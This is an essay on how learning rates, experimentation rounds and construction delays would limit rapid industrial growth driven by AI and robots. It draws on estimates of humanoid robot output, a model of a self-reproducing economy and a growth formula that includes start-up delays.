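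Changing the process too often can also slow learning. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, point out that a process run at large volume doesn't quite match its written recipe. Staff have to find and remove these discrepancies while the company is also trying to improve the recipe, and a new recipe can introduce more discrepancies. Terwiesch and Xu find that a company should delay changes when it knows little at the start, demand is growing steeply, the product will have a short life and learning is difficult. Several of these conditions would probably apply to a new technology that an AI was trying to expand as fast as possible.

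Some experiments barely reduce output. In evolutionary operation, a method that Bohn and Lapré describe, a factory changes its process so slightly that the products are still good enough to sell, then moves further in whichever direction gives better results. Engineers proposed the method decades ago, but factories seem to have rarely used it. Amazon and Google now use the same approach to adjust their web pages.

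Small changes are hard to test because their effects are small. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in yield from 95% to 95.5%, a lid factory would need about 38,000 lids under each of two settings. Making both batches would take two and a half months at 1,000 lids a day, but less than a day at 100,000. High volume can therefore speed up learning without adding rounds that interrupt production, as long as someone varies the settings and records the results.

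### Fast growth brings experience quickly

If output has been doubling every year, each year's production equals everything made before it, so cumulative production also doubles every year. At a learning rate of 20%, costs then fall by 20% a year. An industry growing by 7% a year needs about ten years for the same reduction.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how fast robot output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but that trend may not last because it started from such a small base. In the most comparable historical cases, including American aircraft production in the Second World War, sudden demand raised the yearly growth multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

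Denain and Rivière then looked for bottlenecks. The tightest is the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Existing reducer factories could make only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought reducers. If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

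Suppose output grew steadily to 5 million a year by then. Cumulative production would rise roughly 200-fold from 2025, or between seven and eight doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, a robot would cost about 18% as much as in 2025. Over the same five years, engineers would complete about 17 rounds of three and a half months each, or a little over two per doubling.

The estimates assume that ordinary people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots building other robots. They also show how long learning before doing could take without delaying production. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited money, building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Engineers could carry out some rounds of learning on a small pilot line during construction. A product that needed 35 months of learning would delay a Chinese factory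 by more than two years. If foresight and instant analysis cut that to nine months, the product could be ready at about the same time as the building. Even better foresight would then hardly bring forward the first good output.

Building many factories at once creates the same problem as making many units at once. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's largest plants. If companies built all 20 together from one design, any mistake in the layout would be repeated in every plant. Building one first would let them find the mistake but add at least six months. With good enough foresight, they could risk building all 20 together.

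### Growth without any learning

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of LessWrong posts, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that an economy could grow extremely fast with no improvement in production methods. Binder used US government tables of what 398 industries buy from each other, and data on the machines and buildings each one needs, to calculate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if robots and AI did all the work and industries reinvested everything they made.

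With factories running at their current hours, output would double in about 1.2 years. The estimate is the same if they run day and night, but mining and energy are more expensive and construction causes some delay. This is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about one year. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to start at that speed. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

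The yearly doubling does not depend on an experience curve. Binder notes that the calculation ignores efficiencies from greater volume, so any learning would make growth faster. Rapid growth in products that factories already know how to make requires neither practice nor foresight.

The calculation, however, assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already complete, as Binder says in a comment posted as djbinder. Binder also argues there that long lead times in chipmaking needn't hold up the economy, because it can compensate by having more chip factories. That works for an established process, where twice as many factories produce twice as many chips even if each chip takes three months to make. But suppose a new process needs ten rounds of experiments, each lasting three months. Extra factories can run more experiments in each round, but they can't start the tenth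 round before finishing the ninth.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* returns to delays in its third part, which estimates that production methods better suited to robots could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Let a be the new capital that each unit of capital produces in a year, and L the delay in years before it starts working. The growth rate g then satisfies:

g = a × e^(−gL)

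If a is 1 and L is half a year, output doubles about every 12 months. Suppose every new factory also took a year to ramp up and, for simplicity, produced nothing useful during that time. L would then be 1.5 years, and output would double about every 17 months. A real ramp would slow growth less, because a factory produces something throughout, and later copies of a factory usually ramp up faster than the first.

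Binder's third part is probably too pessimistic in listing the yield curves of chip factories, alongside the time concrete takes to harden, among the delays that AI could not remove. Concrete hardens at a rate set mainly by chemistry, but better foresight, short loops or more engineers could remove some of the rounds in a yield curve.

### When production grows faster than lessons arrive

Very fast growth has the opposite problem, because a factory may make most of its units before learning anything from the earlier ones. The table assumes each round takes three months. Its last column shows how a 20% learning rate, measured when output doubled every year, would change if costs depended only on the number of rounds.

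| Doubling time | Rounds per doubling | Share of all units made in the last three months | Learning rate if only rounds matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 16% | 20% |
| 6 months | 2 | 29% | 11% |
| 3 months | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 month | 1/3 | 88% | 2% |

The last column is a worst case, because each round would also have more units to learn from. But extra units are a poor substitute for rounds when the choices depend on each other. With two options per choice, doubling the number of variants lets the staff settle only one more choice per round.

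Delay also makes mistakes more expensive. Epoch AI describes Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that could double within weeks. If such a system doubled every two weeks and its panels had a fault that appeared after three months, about 99% of all its panels would be less than three months old when the first ones failed. Most of these newer panels would probably have the same fault.

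A producer could reduce this risk by running a few panels under harsher conditions than the rest. If those panels aged 78 times as fast, they would show three months of damage in a little over a day. The producer could then change the design before the next doubling, as long as it had chosen the right conditions to make harsher.
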